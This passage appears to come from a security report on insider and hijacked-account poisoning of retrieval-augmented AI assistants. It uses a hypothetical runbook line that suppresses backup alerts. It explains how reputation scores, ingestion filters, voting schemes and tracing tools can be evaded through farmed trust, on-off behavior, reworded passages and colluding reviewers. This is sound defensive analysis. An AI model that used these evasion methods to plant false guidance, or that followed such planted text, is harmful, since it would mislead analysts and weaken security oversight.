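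Harsh treatment would probably also make the notes worse. An engineer who could lose a job over a wrong line has a reason to leave a stale page alone, because correcting it puts the engineer's name in its history. Staff who would otherwise report their own errors might hide them, as a guilty person would. A blameless review also gives a saboteur some protection, because reviewers look for how the page came to be wrong and may never consider whether the author intended it. Tarn can correct the line at once without deciding whether the error was deliberate, and make accusations only when honest error explains the evidence poorly.

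### The double excuse

Hijacked accounts make the evidence harder to interpret, because Tarn has to decide who made the edit as well as whether it was deliberate. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes two similar uncertainties in medical cases. Investigators of an ordinary murder usually know that there was a crime and have to find out who committed it, but when patients die in a hospital, investigators may not know whether there was a crime at all.

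An intruder who adds a misleading line through the backup engineer's account benefits from the engineer's honest record. Colleagues who find the line will probably assume that a reliable person made a mistake. The engineer may even agree, because few people remember every sentence they added to a wiki eight months ago, and a conscientious employee might accept the blame for somebody else's edit.

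A guilty engineer can use the same uncertainty to look innocent. The engineer can first call the line a mistake, then say that someone must have stolen the account if the evidence of intent becomes too strong. These excuses contradict each other, so an engineer who has already claimed to remember making an honest mistake can't easily switch. An engineer who claims not to remember writing the line can still use either excuse, whether or not that claim is true.

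Session records help with the question of who made the edit. Suppose that owners and intruders are each responsible for half of the malicious edits. After the first match in the Tarn example, the chances are about 56 percent for an honest mistake and 22 percent each for a guilty engineer and an intruder. Assume, as in the earlier example about sessions, that 95 percent of an owner's sessions look normal and 20 percent of an intruder's do:

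| Session in which the edit was made | Honest mistake | Guilty engineer | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks normal | 67% | 27% | 6% |
| Looks unusual | 13% | 5% | 82% |

If the session looks normal, an intruder is very unlikely, but an honest mistake is still much more likely than a guilty engineer. An unusual session is strong evidence of an intruder and would clear most innocent engineers. That evidence is weaker if the engineer expected questions and made the session look stolen. Insiders do tamper with this kind of evidence. Nickolas Sharp, for example, renamed session files at Ubiquiti to implicate coworkers.

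These figures also apply only if the session records still exist. If Tarn keeps sign-in logs for 90 days and nobody questions the line for a year, the page history will still name the account, but there will be no record of who was using it.

### What an assistant leaves out

A careful reader of a wiki page can often see reasons to doubt it. The last edit may be two years old, its author may have left, or a comment may question whether the step still works. An assistant that condenses the page into one recommendation can omit all of these. An instruction that looked old on the wiki then looks like current advice, written in the assistant's usual confident prose. Amazon does not say in its account whether the AI tool showed its engineer how old the wiki page was.

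Lost context matters most for outdated steps, because the date is often the only visible sign that something is wrong. It also matters when an analyst has written in a closed ticket that backups were the likely but unconfirmed cause. If the assistant repeats only the cause and the next analyst pastes it into a new ticket, the guess is now recorded as a finding, even though nobody lied.

A malicious author gains another excuse when an assistant restates the note. Amazon said the tool had "inferred" the bad advice from the page, so the error could have been in the page, the inference or both. A Tarn engineer whose note misled the assistant could say that the assistant had misread it. Sometimes that would be true, and an investigator could check only by comparing the original text with the answer.

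Automatically generated runbooks can hide the source more thoroughly. In the system that Unnikrishnan and colleagues built, every command in a new guide must exactly match text that an engineer wrote in an earlier incident. This rule stops the model from inventing commands, but it doesn't check whether the engineer was right or honest, so a misleading comment from an authorized account would satisfy it. The guide would then combine that comment with material from many other incidents, and readers who noticed the apparent mistake would have to trace it back to the original ticket to learn who wrote it.

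## Why an author's good record protects retrieval so little

Tarn may never learn whether the line about night-time alerts was a mistake or a lie, but it could still try to limit the harm from such lines by having its assistant prefer notes by people who are usually right. The search formula described earlier compares only text, so it gives a page by an engineer with a ten-year record of careful work no advantage over a page by last week's intern. An *author reputation* is a score for how far to believe an author, computed from past contributions, role or standing. Adding one to the search helps against some kinds of bad document, but much less against insiders and hijackers, because they write under good records that they have either earned or stolen.

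### A fixed weight for each kind of source

The simplest method is to set the weights by hand. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each type of source a number: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text, with a few others in between. Their software first fetches three times as many documents as it needs, by similarity alone. It then multiplies each document's similarity to the question by the weight of its source and keeps the top five:

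$$\text{score}(q,d)=\text{sim}(q,d)\times\lambda(s_d)$$

Here $\lambda(s_d)$ is the weight for document $d$'s source type. The first batch must contain more than five documents because reordering the same five could not bring in better ones.

The researchers tried this with ten questions on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to be misleading. The relevant share of the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the misleading share fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 misleading results to 14 across all ten questions. On two questions the misleading share rose, apparently because the new ranking pushed down harmless documents from weak sources and made room for misleading ones. "Relevant" meant only that a document matched the topic, so the larger improvement doesn't show that the retrieved text was truer.

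The experiment also tested an easy version of the problem, because every misleading document carried one of two low-weight labels, AI-generated or user-generated. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that someone who put a high-reliability label on misleading text would avoid the penalty entirely. An insider wouldn't need to forge the label, since the wiki would correctly record that the page came from a senior engineer's account. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the weights themselves and ran no significance test, and they call the results exploratory.

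### Authority from later agreement

Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *AuthRank*, calculate the weight instead of choosing it. Their system is meant for threat intelligence, the reports about attackers that security teams collect from many outside sources. It borrows PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports seldom link to each other, so a language model compares pairs of documents and infers the links. If a newer document continues what an older one says, the software adds a link from the newer to the older, with a weight between 0 and 1. The authority of document $i$ is then

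$$\alpha(d_i)=\frac{1-\beta}{n}+\beta\sum_{j}\frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}\,\alpha(d_j)$$

where $n$ is the number of documents, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the link from document $j$ to document $i$, and $\beta$ is 0.85. A document gains authority when other documents, especially authoritative ones, agree with it later. The software also reduces the authority of old documents, by one percent of the original value for each month past a set age. Writing $\alpha'$ for authority after this reduction, the credibility of author $x$ is the average over the set $D_x$ of that author's earlier documents:

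$$C(x)=\frac{1}{|D_x|}\sum_{d\in D_x}\alpha'(d)$$

The software adds an author term (averaged if there are several authors) to the document's own authority and rescales the total to between 0 and 1. The author term gives a new document by a respected author a higher starting score before anything else has corroborated it, and would do the same for a false note by that author.

When Jia and colleagues added poisoned documents to MS MARCO, a public set of questions and answers, their method raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 percent in most cases. MS MARCO has no author names or dates, so the improvement came from the links between documents, and the test didn't cover the method's author term. The researchers also ran five test questions, which they describe as illustrative, on about 300 excerpts from threat reports and news. The system answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth,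 for which the search had returned only poisoned text.

The paper assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the authority scores, and it leaves two obvious countermoves for later work: impersonating a respected author and deliberately building up authority. It also notes that a new author with something important to report starts with a low score, but it does not measure how often the system would suppress such reports.

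### Reliability from agreement between sources

RA-RAG, an earlier system, estimates how reliable each source is by checking sources against one another. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe a procedure that needs no human fact-checker:

1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
2. A language model answers a set of factual questions separately from each source's documents, or replies that it doesn't know.
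3. For each question, a weighted vote selects the winning answer.
4. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winners. Questions it could not answer don't count.
5. The software recalculates the weights and repeats the vote until they settle.

With $v_i$ for the weight of source $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ for its answer, the vote and the new weight are

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_u\sum_i v_i\,\mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i=u),\qquad v_i=N\hat{w}_i-1$$

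where $\hat{w}_i$ is the reliability from step 4 and $N$ is the number of sources. With nine sources, one that agrees with the winners 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that agrees 10 percent of the time gets −0.1, so a mostly false source has almost no say.

In one test the researchers built nine sources, some right 90 percent of the time and the rest 10 percent. A plain majority vote got much worse once more than four of the nine were bad, while RA-RAG held up well. Its estimates of reliability were also fairly close for real sources. Professional fact-checkers found one politician's statements true 16.5 percent of the time, and RA-RAG estimated 17.5 percent. For a social media account that posts breaking news, the figures were 74 and 66 percent.

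Many news outlets had covered the politician's claims, but Hwang and colleagues warn that the method is hard to apply to specialized topics with few references. The system also updates its estimates only periodically, so a reliable source could suddenly put out a lot of false information, for instance after somebody hacked its account, and keep its high weight until the next update. The researchers call such cases uncommon, but they are one of the main risks to plan for at a company worried about stolen accounts.

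### Counting good and bad notes

A company's wiki has something that public collections often lack, which is a named account for every edit. Tarn could therefore score people directly by how their earlier notes turned out. The standard tool is a *Beta reputation*, which treats an author's reliability as an unknown probability and updates the estimate after every verdict. For an author with $g$ good notes and $b$ bad ones, the usual form is

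$$R=\frac{g+1}{g+b+2}$$

The added 1 and 2 give an author with no record a score of 0.5. The method is more than twenty years old. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) use a version of it in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* and credit earlier work, including Jøsang and Ismail's *The Beta Reputation System* (2002).

Suppose the backup engineer at Tarn has written 400 notes, all of them good. The engineer's score is 401/402, or 0.9975. If Tarn discovers that the engineer's next note is false, the score falls to 401/403, or 0.9950. A newer colleague with ten good notes and no bad ones has a score of 11/12, about 0.917. Tarn would have to discover 36 bad notes by the engineer before the engineer's score fell below the colleague's.

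| Method | Where the score comes from | What can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Source-aware reranking | Weights that people choose for each type of source | Somebody changes the weight, or feedback marks the source's documents as bad |
| AuthRank | Agreement from later documents, plus the author's average | Age, or a lack of later documents that agree |
| RA-RAG | Agreement with a weighted vote of all sources | Disagreement with the vote, at the next update |
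| Beta reputation | Verdicts on the author's earlier notes | A verdict that a note was bad |

AuthRank and RA-RAG have no direct way to use a finding that a particular note was false. Even if Tarn proved that the engineer lied, the scores would change only if that finding changed which documents agree with each other.

### The record belongs to the past

One bad note in 401 is an excellent record, and the next note will very probably be right if the engineer goes on working as before. That condition no longer holds when an intruder takes over the account, because someone else is writing the notes. It may also fail when the engineer has just been demoted, since the same person may now be writing with a different purpose, as the CERT saboteurs did. The 400 old notes were honest in both cases, but they are poor evidence about the next one.

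An attacker can also build a good record on purpose. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found a back door in xz Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. The back door came from an account called Jia Tan, which had contributed useful work to the project for more than two years and had become a maintainer with the right to publish releases. Judged only by its contributions, the account would have scored well until Freund reported it. He found the back door because remote logins on a machine he was testing were taking about half a second longer than they should have.

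The xz back door was hidden code, and a false sentence in a runbook would not cause the kind of slowdown that exposed it. But the account gained its position by making useful contributions, which would work just as well inside a company. The North Korean IT workers described earlier also did real work for months under false names, although mostly for the salary.

### How a good record promotes a false note

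A score based on an author's record can fail to stop a false note. If the search also uses that score to rank documents, it can place the false note above accurate ones.

Suppose that Tarn gives senior engineers a weight of 0.95 and new analysts 0.50, borrowing two of the numbers that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used for types of source. An analyst asks the assistant about an alert on the backup account. A new analyst has written a correct note that closely matches the question, with a similarity of 0.85. The false note from the senior engineer's account has a similarity of 0.80. A search by similarity alone would put the correct note first. With the weights, the scores are

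$$0.80\times0.95=0.76\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.85\times0.50\approx0.43$$

and the false note wins easily. No amount of careful writing by the new analyst could change this, because even a perfect similarity of 1 would give the correct note only 0.50.

The assistant usually retrieves several notes, so it may still retrieve both. As with the two sales reports, a reader who saw both might become suspicious. Reputation scores can remove that protection. Jia and colleagues suggest attaching the authority score to each document and telling an AI agent to defer to the higher score when sources conflict. At Tarn, an agent with that instruction would choose the false note, and the analyst might never see that the notes had conflicted.

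In a SOC, authority based on agreement can also grow when people follow bad advice. When analysts close tickets because of the Tarn line, their closure notes come later than the runbook page and continue what it says. AuthRank's rules would probably count each note as a link to the page, which would raise the page's authority. A correction would start with no links. Jia and colleagues also found that their software sometimes linked clean documents to malicious ones, largely because the malicious ones contained many true statements. A long runbook page that is accurate except for one false line would be an extreme example. The SOC examples are inferences from how the method works, and nobody appears to have tested it on tickets and runbooks.

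### Few notes are ever checked

A Beta reputation changes only when somebody decides whether a note was good or bad. In most companies nobody does this systematically, and retrieval research has no standard method for it. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed published defenses and found none that both kept a trust score for each source and defined how feedback would update it.

Tarn would have to decide how to treat notes that nobody has checked. If it ignores them, most authors will have hardly any record. If it counts them as good until somebody objects, scores will rise simply because people don't check. Suppose Tarn takes the second option and properly checks one note in 50. An author who wrote only false notes would get one bad mark and 49 good ones for every 50 notes, and would settle at a score of about 0.98. Because of the trust trap, managers may also check respected authors' notes less often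 than other people's.

If the assistant's existing document filter also updated authors' scores, its errors would compound. A wrong judgment would lower an honest author's score, and the lower score would make the next wrong judgment more likely. When Kumar and Sahaym simulated a system that used its own decisions as feedback, every honest source eventually lost its good standing.

The Tarn line is especially hard to check, because it tells analysts to close the alerts that could disprove it.

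### Colleagues who score alike and topics with one author

Reputation can change a ranking only when the authors' scores differ. Public collections run from medical journals to anonymous posts, but the people who may edit Tarn's backup pages are mostly competent staff with good records. Suppose their scores all lie between 0.97 and 0.99. A false note with a similarity of 0.80 and the best score gets 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792, and a correct one with a similarity of 0.85 and the worst score gets 0.85 × 0.97 ≈ 0.825. The correct note ranks higher, as it would have on similarity alone.

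Tarn could widen the range of its weights. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon narrowed theirs to a range of 0.25, the share of relevant results on four questions rose only from 0.50 to 0.55. With their original range of 0.65, it rose to 0.80. Inside a company, though, a wide range would mostly separate long-serving staff from new ones. The false note from the senior engineer's account would rank first again, and the notes ranked lower would include new staff's corrections to outdated pages.

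Some topics have only one author, such as the program in the CERT files that only one IT manager knew about. No score can rank his page below a better one, because no better page exists. RA-RAG would make this worse, because when only one source can answer a question, its answer automatically wins the vote and the software counts the source as having agreed with the winner. An author who wrote falsehoods only on subjects nobody else covered would appear perfectly reliable.

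A search system can refuse to answer when it finds only a low-scoring document, as AuthRank did in one of its tests. That works when the only author is a stranger, but a note by the sole expert on a company's backups is unlikely to have a low score.

### On-off behavior and faster forgetting

An author can also write bad notes only occasionally. In *on-off behavior*, someone behaves well long enough to gain or regain trust, misuses it, and then behaves well again. A long record makes this easier, since one bad note hardly changes a score based on 400 good ones.

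A common remedy is to give old evidence less weight. Each time a new verdict arrives, the software multiplies the earlier counts of good and bad notes by a number slightly below 1. If that number is 0.98, a record never counts for more than 50 notes, however long it is, because $1/(1-0.98)=50$. One discovered bad note then lowers a spotless score from 1.00 to 0.98 (ignoring the starting values), a drop eight times as large as in the earlier example. But the bad note also loses about half its weight after 35 more good notes, so a patient author can wait for the score to recover.

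Kumar and Sahaym therefore make bad evidence fade more slowly. Their system multiplies the good count by 0.98 but the bad count by 0.995, so a bad note takes about 139 verdicts to lose half its weight. If a fraction $p$ of an author's checked notes turn out bad, the bad count settles at $200p$ and the good count at $50(1-p)$. The estimated share of bad notes is then

$$\frac{200p}{200p+50(1-p)}=\frac{4p}{1+3p}$$

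An author whose notes are bad 10 percent of the time gets an estimate of about 31 percent, a heavy penalty that makes on-off behavior much less worthwhile.

The same formula applies to an honest author whose good notes people wrongly judge to be bad 10 percent of the time, because the software uses only the verdicts. Kumar and Sahaym worked out how often this can happen before an honest author ranks below a stranger. The limit depends on the share of bad material assumed for a stranger, which was 34.3 percent in their experiments. If both kinds of evidence fade equally fast, the limit equals that share. With the harsher rule, it falls to 11.5 percent. For an assumed share of 5 percent, which is probably more realistic for a company wiki, they put that limit at 1.3 percent.

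Engineers whose systems change every month will have more outdated lines in their notes than engineers whose systems never change, so they will probably have more lines judged wrong. A rule that punishes wrong lines harshly could therefore lower the standing of the people who maintain the most difficult pages.

Even under the harsher rule, a source with a perfect record keeps plenty of credit. Using simulated trust records, Kumar and Sahaym calculated that a source with the best possible record would need 19 confirmed bad documents in a row to fall to the level of a stranger. With the 5 percent figure, it would need three. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's optional feedback rule is more lenient. It adds 0.015 to a source's weight for a relevant result and subtracts 0.025 for a misleading one, so a source would keep its weight if three in every eight of its results were misleading and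 the rest relevant.

All these penalties come after somebody discovers a bad note. An author always has full standing when their first false note goes out, and the person who wrote the Tarn line may have needed only one false note.

### An experiment with farmed trust

*Farmed trust* is a good record that somebody builds in order to misuse it. Kumar and Sahaym tested what it adds to an attack. Their filter estimates the probability that each retrieved document is poisoned and blocks the document if that probability reaches a threshold, which depends on the source's trust score. In the setting they used for general-knowledge questions, the threshold is 0.5 for an unknown source, 0.8 for a source with the best possible record, and about 0.05 for one with the worst.

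The attacker in this experiment reworded poisoned passages and tried them on the filter, up to 500 times each, to find versions that would get through. The filter missed all of the reworded passages when they came from a source with farmed trust, 96.6 percent when trust scores were in use without farming, and 97.7 percent when there were no trust scores. It missed about 3 percent of the passages that the attacker had not reworded, with or without farming.

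Farming therefore explains very little of the failure. The filter was already missing nearly everything because the new wording had fooled the part that reads the text. The figure of 1.000 does not prove that a good reputation defeats such filters, and the small gap between 0.966 and 0.977 does not show that trust scores helped. In these experiments, the source alone revealed whether a document was poisoned, so Kumar and Sahaym warn that none of their trust figures is a detection result.

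A plainly worded false sentence about backup schedules would get through more easily. It contains nothing that such a filter is designed to detect, so its estimated probability would probably be low. Both unknown and trusted authors could then get it past the threshold, and only an author with a very bad record would have trouble. Kumar and Sahaym list this case, "the veracity of a fluent falsehood with legitimate provenance", as out of scope for their study.

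### Authority claimed in the text

Everything above concerns recorded authorship, which is the account the wiki logged for the edit. An author can also write a claim of authority into the document itself, such as a supposed endorsement from an official body. The two are easy to confuse, but a company needs different defenses for them.

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that relies partly on claimed authority. Language models tend to rely on what they learned in training when a retrieved document contradicts it. The researchers suspected that endorsements from respected institutions and recent dates would overcome this tendency, much as people defer to experts. With one planted document per question, six language models gave the planted answer an average of 87.0, 81.5 and 77.8 percent of the time on three sets of questions. The planted documents also closely followed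 the structure of each question, so these figures don't show how much the claims of authority contributed.

Taking the author's name only from the sign-in system protects a reputation score from false claims. Kumar and Sahaym's software ignores everything a document states about itself, so, as they expected, feeding it false metadata changed nothing. However, the language model still reads the text after the search has ranked it, and an impressive claim can influence the answer then.

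At Tarn, an intruder using an intern's account might write that the backup team had approved a change. The page history would still show the intern's account, so an analyst could notice the mismatch if the assistant displayed the recorded author next to the text. If the line came from the backup engineer's account, the recorded author would match the claimed authority, whoever had been using the account.

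### Which attackers a reputation score does deter

Reputation scores still help, and the best evidence comes from attackers who have no reputation. Jia and colleagues wrote a blog post under the name of an invented security executive. Much like the Tarn line, it called a suspicious web address harmless and advised security teams to suppress alerts about it. Similarity search ranked the post first, and the assistant reported that the address was benign. AuthRank gave the post an authority score of only 0.05 and ranked another document first. The assistant then answered that it didn't know, because it had no authoritative information.

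This was a single test, but it shows the kind of author the method handles well. Nobody else in the collection agreed with the post, and its author had no earlier documents. An intruder who controls an intern's or contractor's account is in nearly the same position. If Tarn gives such accounts little weight, the intruder has to steal a more senior account or spend months earning a record. Both take effort and give Tarn more chances to notice. But intruders have other reasons to steal senior accounts, and an intruder who already has one needs no extra effort.

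Tarn could also limit how much a good record helps. In Kumar and Sahaym's system, the trust score can raise the odds that a document is poisoned up to 20-fold for a bad record, but lower them no more than 4-fold for a good one. With a limit like this, Tarn could hold back notes from unknown accounts without letting a senior author's name overrule all other evidence.

Another refinement would be to score authors separately on each topic. The backup engineer may deserve a high score on backups and none on payroll, so an intruder who used the account to edit payroll pages would get no benefit from the engineer's record. Separate scores also drop more when a bad note is discovered. If the 400 good notes cover 20 topics evenly, each topic has 20, and the engineer's score on backups is 21/22, or about 0.955. One discovered bad note would lower it to 21/23, or about 0.913, whereas it would lower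 a single overall score only from 0.9975 to 0.9950. But many people would have almost no record on most topics, and the Tarn line is about backups, where the engineer's score would be highest.

Checking for signs that somebody else is using the account might help more against hijackers. Tarn could withhold the benefit of a good record from any edit made in an unusual session, such as one from a new device or shortly after a password reset. In the earlier example, this rule would affect 80 percent of an intruder's sessions and 5 percent of the engineer's own. None of the experiments described here tested such a rule, or separate scores for each topic. The rule would also not stop an engineer who plants a false line during a normal session.

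## Checks that do not depend on trusting the author

Some checks work the same way whoever wrote a note, unlike reputation scores and session checks. Tarn can examine the text, ask a second person to approve it, compare it with other evidence, or limit what it can cause. Most published experiments test software that examines text. The other checks are mostly older, and some come from accounting, where people with permission to write in the books have always been able to falsify them.

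### Filters that examine new documents

An ingestion filter examines a document before it enters the search index. Some filters check for strange wording, and others check where the document's vector lies. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, studied a filter that relies on vectors. It counts how many of several thousand sample questions would retrieve the new document and rejects the document if the count is unusually high. The researchers set the threshold so that the filter would wrongly reject 1 percent of honest documents.

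Planting ten documents close to a single question defeated the filter. Each document matched few other questions, so the filter admitted it, and the ten filled all ten places in the search results. A language model reading those results repeated the planted claim for 88 percent of the target questions, and never did so without the planted documents. The planted text was ordinary prose, and a perplexity filter flagged none of it.

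Pathak and Sharma then trained a classifier on everything such a filter could measure, using thousands of examples. It caught 4.2 percent of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The classifier easily told the attacks from well-established content, but only because the attacks lay in parts of the collection with few documents. Honest uploads on niche subjects lie there too, and the classifier flagged 3.8 percent of those. A company wiki probably covers mostly niche subjects.

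The researchers also proved a limit that no cleverer filter of this type can escape. Let $A$ be the distribution of what attackers submit and $B$ the distribution of what honest users submit. Then

$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false-positive rate}\le \text{TV}(A,B)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The same reasoning applies to any filter that reads only the text. Suppose that saboteurs and honest engineers write the backup line in exactly the same words. The distance is then 0, and a filter can catch more saboteurs only by rejecting equally many honest engineers.

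Pathak and Sharma got much better results with a second detector, which runs after people have searched. It looks for groups of recent documents that few questions retrieve apart from the attacker's target question. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 honest uploads, it caught every attack at the same false-positive rate. They warn that it works less well on popular questions and against attackers who add documents slowly. The Tarn line is a single edit to an old page that analysts consult whenever the alert fires, so this detector would have little to detect. Pathak and Sharma also suggest admitting documents only from vetted sources, which they say shifts the problem "from geometry to identity", but an insider has already passed the vetting.

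Good published results for filters that run at search time may also be misleading. Kumar and Sahaym found that at least eight of 21 published evaluations used planted passages containing a copy of the target question. When they deleted the copied question and changed nothing else, one filter missed 76.3 percent of the planted passages, up from 19.1 percent. An insider writing a runbook line has no reason to include the analyst's exact question. Kumar and Sahaym also tested a filter that looks for contradictions between retrieved documents. On general-knowledge questions, it missed 93.5 percent of the planted passages and blocked 45.8 percent of the genuine ones.

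### Combining separate answers

Another approach accepts that some false text will get into the index and limits its influence on the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced an early system of this kind, RobustRAG. One version works as follows:

1. The software divides the retrieved passages into small groups, which can be as small as one passage.
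2. The model answers the question separately from each group, so a false passage affects only its own group's answer.
3. The software extracts keywords from the answers and counts each keyword once per answer.
4. The model writes a final answer from the most frequent keywords, without seeing the passages again.

Xiang and colleagues mainly tested small attacks, such as one planted passage among ten, and attack success fell from over 90 percent to roughly 10 percent with their method. For 38 percent of the questions in one set, they could also prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the planted text was. They point out that any such method needs more useful honest passages than malicious ones.

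Tarn could fail that condition after a single false edit. Suppose the assistant retrieves six passages about the backup alert: the runbook page, four tickets that analysts closed because of that page, and one correct note from a new analyst who noticed that the backups finish at two. Given the page or any one of the tickets alone, the model answers that the alert is harmless, so the correct note is outvoted five to one. Each ticket adds a vote for the false line even though the analysts who closed the tickets were honest.

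In general, if $t$ retrieved tickets repeat the false line and $c$ independent passages contradict it, the correct answer can win only if

$$c>1+t$$

With five retrieved passages, the page and two tickets are enough for a majority.

Tarn could count origins instead of passages. The page and the tickets that relied on it would then count together as one source, the new analyst's note would count as another, and the assistant could report the disagreement. This requires a record of which page each analyst followed. People rarely write that down when they close a ticket, but an assistant that drafts the closing comment could record it automatically.

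### Signatures

To create a digital signature, the author's software signs a short fingerprint of the text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the secret key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true.

Microsoft's guide for organizations adopting AI tools recommends signing sources. At Tarn, signatures would expose someone who altered the page directly in the wiki's database or replaced the text on its way to the search index. Whether they would expose an intruder depends on where Tarn keeps the keys. An intruder with only a stolen session cookie can get a valid signature if the wiki signs for anyone with a valid session, but not if the engineer has to touch a hardware key for each sensitive edit.

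A malicious engineer could sign a false note as easily as a true one, but the signature would make it harder to claim later that someone else wrote the note using a stolen session.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a system that starts from a user's report of a question and the wrong answer to it. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question, then gives the model one small group of texts at a time to see whether the same wrong answer comes back. It stops widening the search once half of the groups no longer lead to that answer.

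The software then scores each collected text on three things: how close the text's vector is to the question's, how well the text predicts the question's wording, and how well it predicts the wrong answer. It standardizes and averages the scores, divides the texts into two clusters, and labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned. In the main tests it wrongly flagged at most 3 percent of the honest texts and missed almost none of the planted ones. Removing the texts it flagged reduced the attacks' success to nearly zero.

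These results may overstate RAGOrigin's performance. Kumar and Sahaym found the target question copied into all 500 of the planted texts they examined from this evaluation, and into none of 9,500 clean ones. Two of RAGOrigin's three scores measure closeness to the question, so the copied wording probably made the planted texts easier to identify.

At Tarn, the system would probably flag the runbook page along with the tickets that repeat it. That would help with cleanup, but somebody first has to report the answer as wrong, and analysts who close the alerts have no reason to.

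RAGOrigin also can't establish intent. To identify errors not caused by poisoning, Zhang and colleagues ask the model the same question without any retrieved text. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model. This test identified 97 percent of the non-poisoning errors they collected. But without retrieved text, a model has no information about Tarn's backups, so the test couldn't distinguish an honest but outdated page from sabotage.

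In one test the researchers did consider an insider, a malicious content administrator who deletes every text containing the correct answer. RAGOrigin still identified nearly all the planted texts. A different insider could misuse the system by reporting a correct answer as wrong. The software always divides the texts into two clusters, so it would still flag some text, possibly an accurate page. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person verify the result before anyone deletes a document.

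### The Clark–Wilson model

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had concentrated on secrecy, which mattered most to the military, and neglected integrity, which businesses needed. They based their policy on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a workshop that October, by the US standards agency NIST. The *Clark–Wilson integrity model* deals with improper changes by authorized users, such as a bookkeeper who needs permission to write in the ledger and uses it to steal.

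In this model, users can change important data only through procedures that somebody has checked, and each procedure must leave the data in a valid state. Double-entry bookkeeping is the classic example of such a well-formed transaction, because every payment appears in two accounts and a lone false entry puts the books out of balance. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and every procedure writes to a log. Separate verification procedures check that the data is valid, as a stock count checks a warehouse's books. A person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

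A wiki breaks nearly all of these rules. It handles every edit with a single procedure that accepts any text, so the system can't distinguish a spelling correction from an instruction to ignore an alert.

Tarn could instead require a form for anything that suppresses alerts. The engineer would enter the account, the servers, the start and end times, the program that should be reading the files, and where the copies should go. The software could then reject an exception that covers the whole night if the backup job runs for only one hour, whether the engineer was careless or dishonest.

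Requiring an approved form would not catch a false entry that fits the form, such as an exception that lists the right hour but also hides an intruder working during it. Free text would also remain on the wiki, so the assistant would need to accept only the approved form as grounds for closing an alert.

The CERT case files provide some support for controls of this kind. Moore and colleagues found that 93 percent of the insiders in their modeled sabotage cases exploited weak access controls, including the ability to put code into use without verification. The percentage doesn't show how many of those insiders stronger controls would have stopped.

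### Separation of duties

*Separation of duties* is the rule that no one can complete a sensitive action alone. A company can assign fixed roles, so that the backup team writes exceptions and only the SOC approves them. It can also let the same people do both jobs, as long as nobody approves their own work. This more flexible version suits a small company, where two backup engineers could approve each other's edits.

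The software has to compare people rather than accounts. The saboteur in CERT's files who secretly created accounts in three executives' names could have used one of those accounts to approve his own edit. Tarn would therefore have to check that every account with approval rights belongs to a real person who knows about it.

### How well reviewers find plausible errors

There appears to be no published test of whether reviewers can find false lines planted in runbooks, and the related evidence is mixed. The StepFly annotators found many faults in Microsoft's guides, but SigmaHQ's maintainers accepted exclusions that were much too wide.

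The difference is probably whether the reviewer can see the fault by reading the text. A fixed date in a database query looks wrong to anyone who knows the query should change with each incident. A statement that backups run at night looks fine whether or not it is true. A reviewer who only reads the Tarn edit is likely to approve it, so the reviewer needs a specific task, such as looking up the backup schedule and attaching a copy.

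A language model could do a first review, but the text it reviews can mislead it. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier tracing system, RAGForensics, which asks a model to pick out the texts behind a wrong answer. The system found almost all the planted texts in some attacks. In an attack called Phantom, the model passed 79 percent of the planted texts as harmless on one set of questions and 87 percent on another, because instructions inside the texts misled it. The model also had the advantage of being told which answer was wrong, which a reviewer of a new edit would not know.

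Tarn could measure how often its reviewers catch false edits by adding some to the review queue and removing them before they reach a live page. If reviewers caught six out of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 30 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 12 to 54 percent.

### What collusion does to two-person approval

Suppose an honest reviewer catches a plausible false line with probability $d$. One reviewer misses it with probability $1-d$, and two independent reviewers both miss it with probability $(1-d)^2$. If $d$ is 0.3, the line gets past one reviewer 70 percent of the time and past two 49 percent of the time. Reviewers who rely on the same outdated page are not independent, so a second one may add almost nothing.

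If the reviewer is an accomplice, the false line gets through, and later readers may trust it more than an unreviewed edit because it has two names behind it. Colluders may know each other well, like the Akhter brothers. An intruder can approve the edit from a second hijacked account without needing an accomplice.

Authors should therefore not choose their own reviewers. Suppose ten people can review the edit and one is an accomplice. If the software picks a reviewer at random, the false line gets through with probability

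$$0.1+0.9\times0.7=0.73$$

This is only slightly worse than the 70 percent for an honest reviewer and much better than certain approval. The author must not be able to keep withdrawing and resubmitting the edit until the accomplice is chosen to review it. Another drawback of random choice is that few of the ten may understand backups. In a team of two, random choice achieves nothing because only one other person can review the edit.

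More signatures from the same group may not help either, as in the Uber case. A reviewer from outside the group with no stake in the outcome would be more useful.

### The cost of review

The following figures are illustrative. If Tarn's staff make 50 edits a day and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing everything takes

$$50\times10=500\text{ minutes}$$

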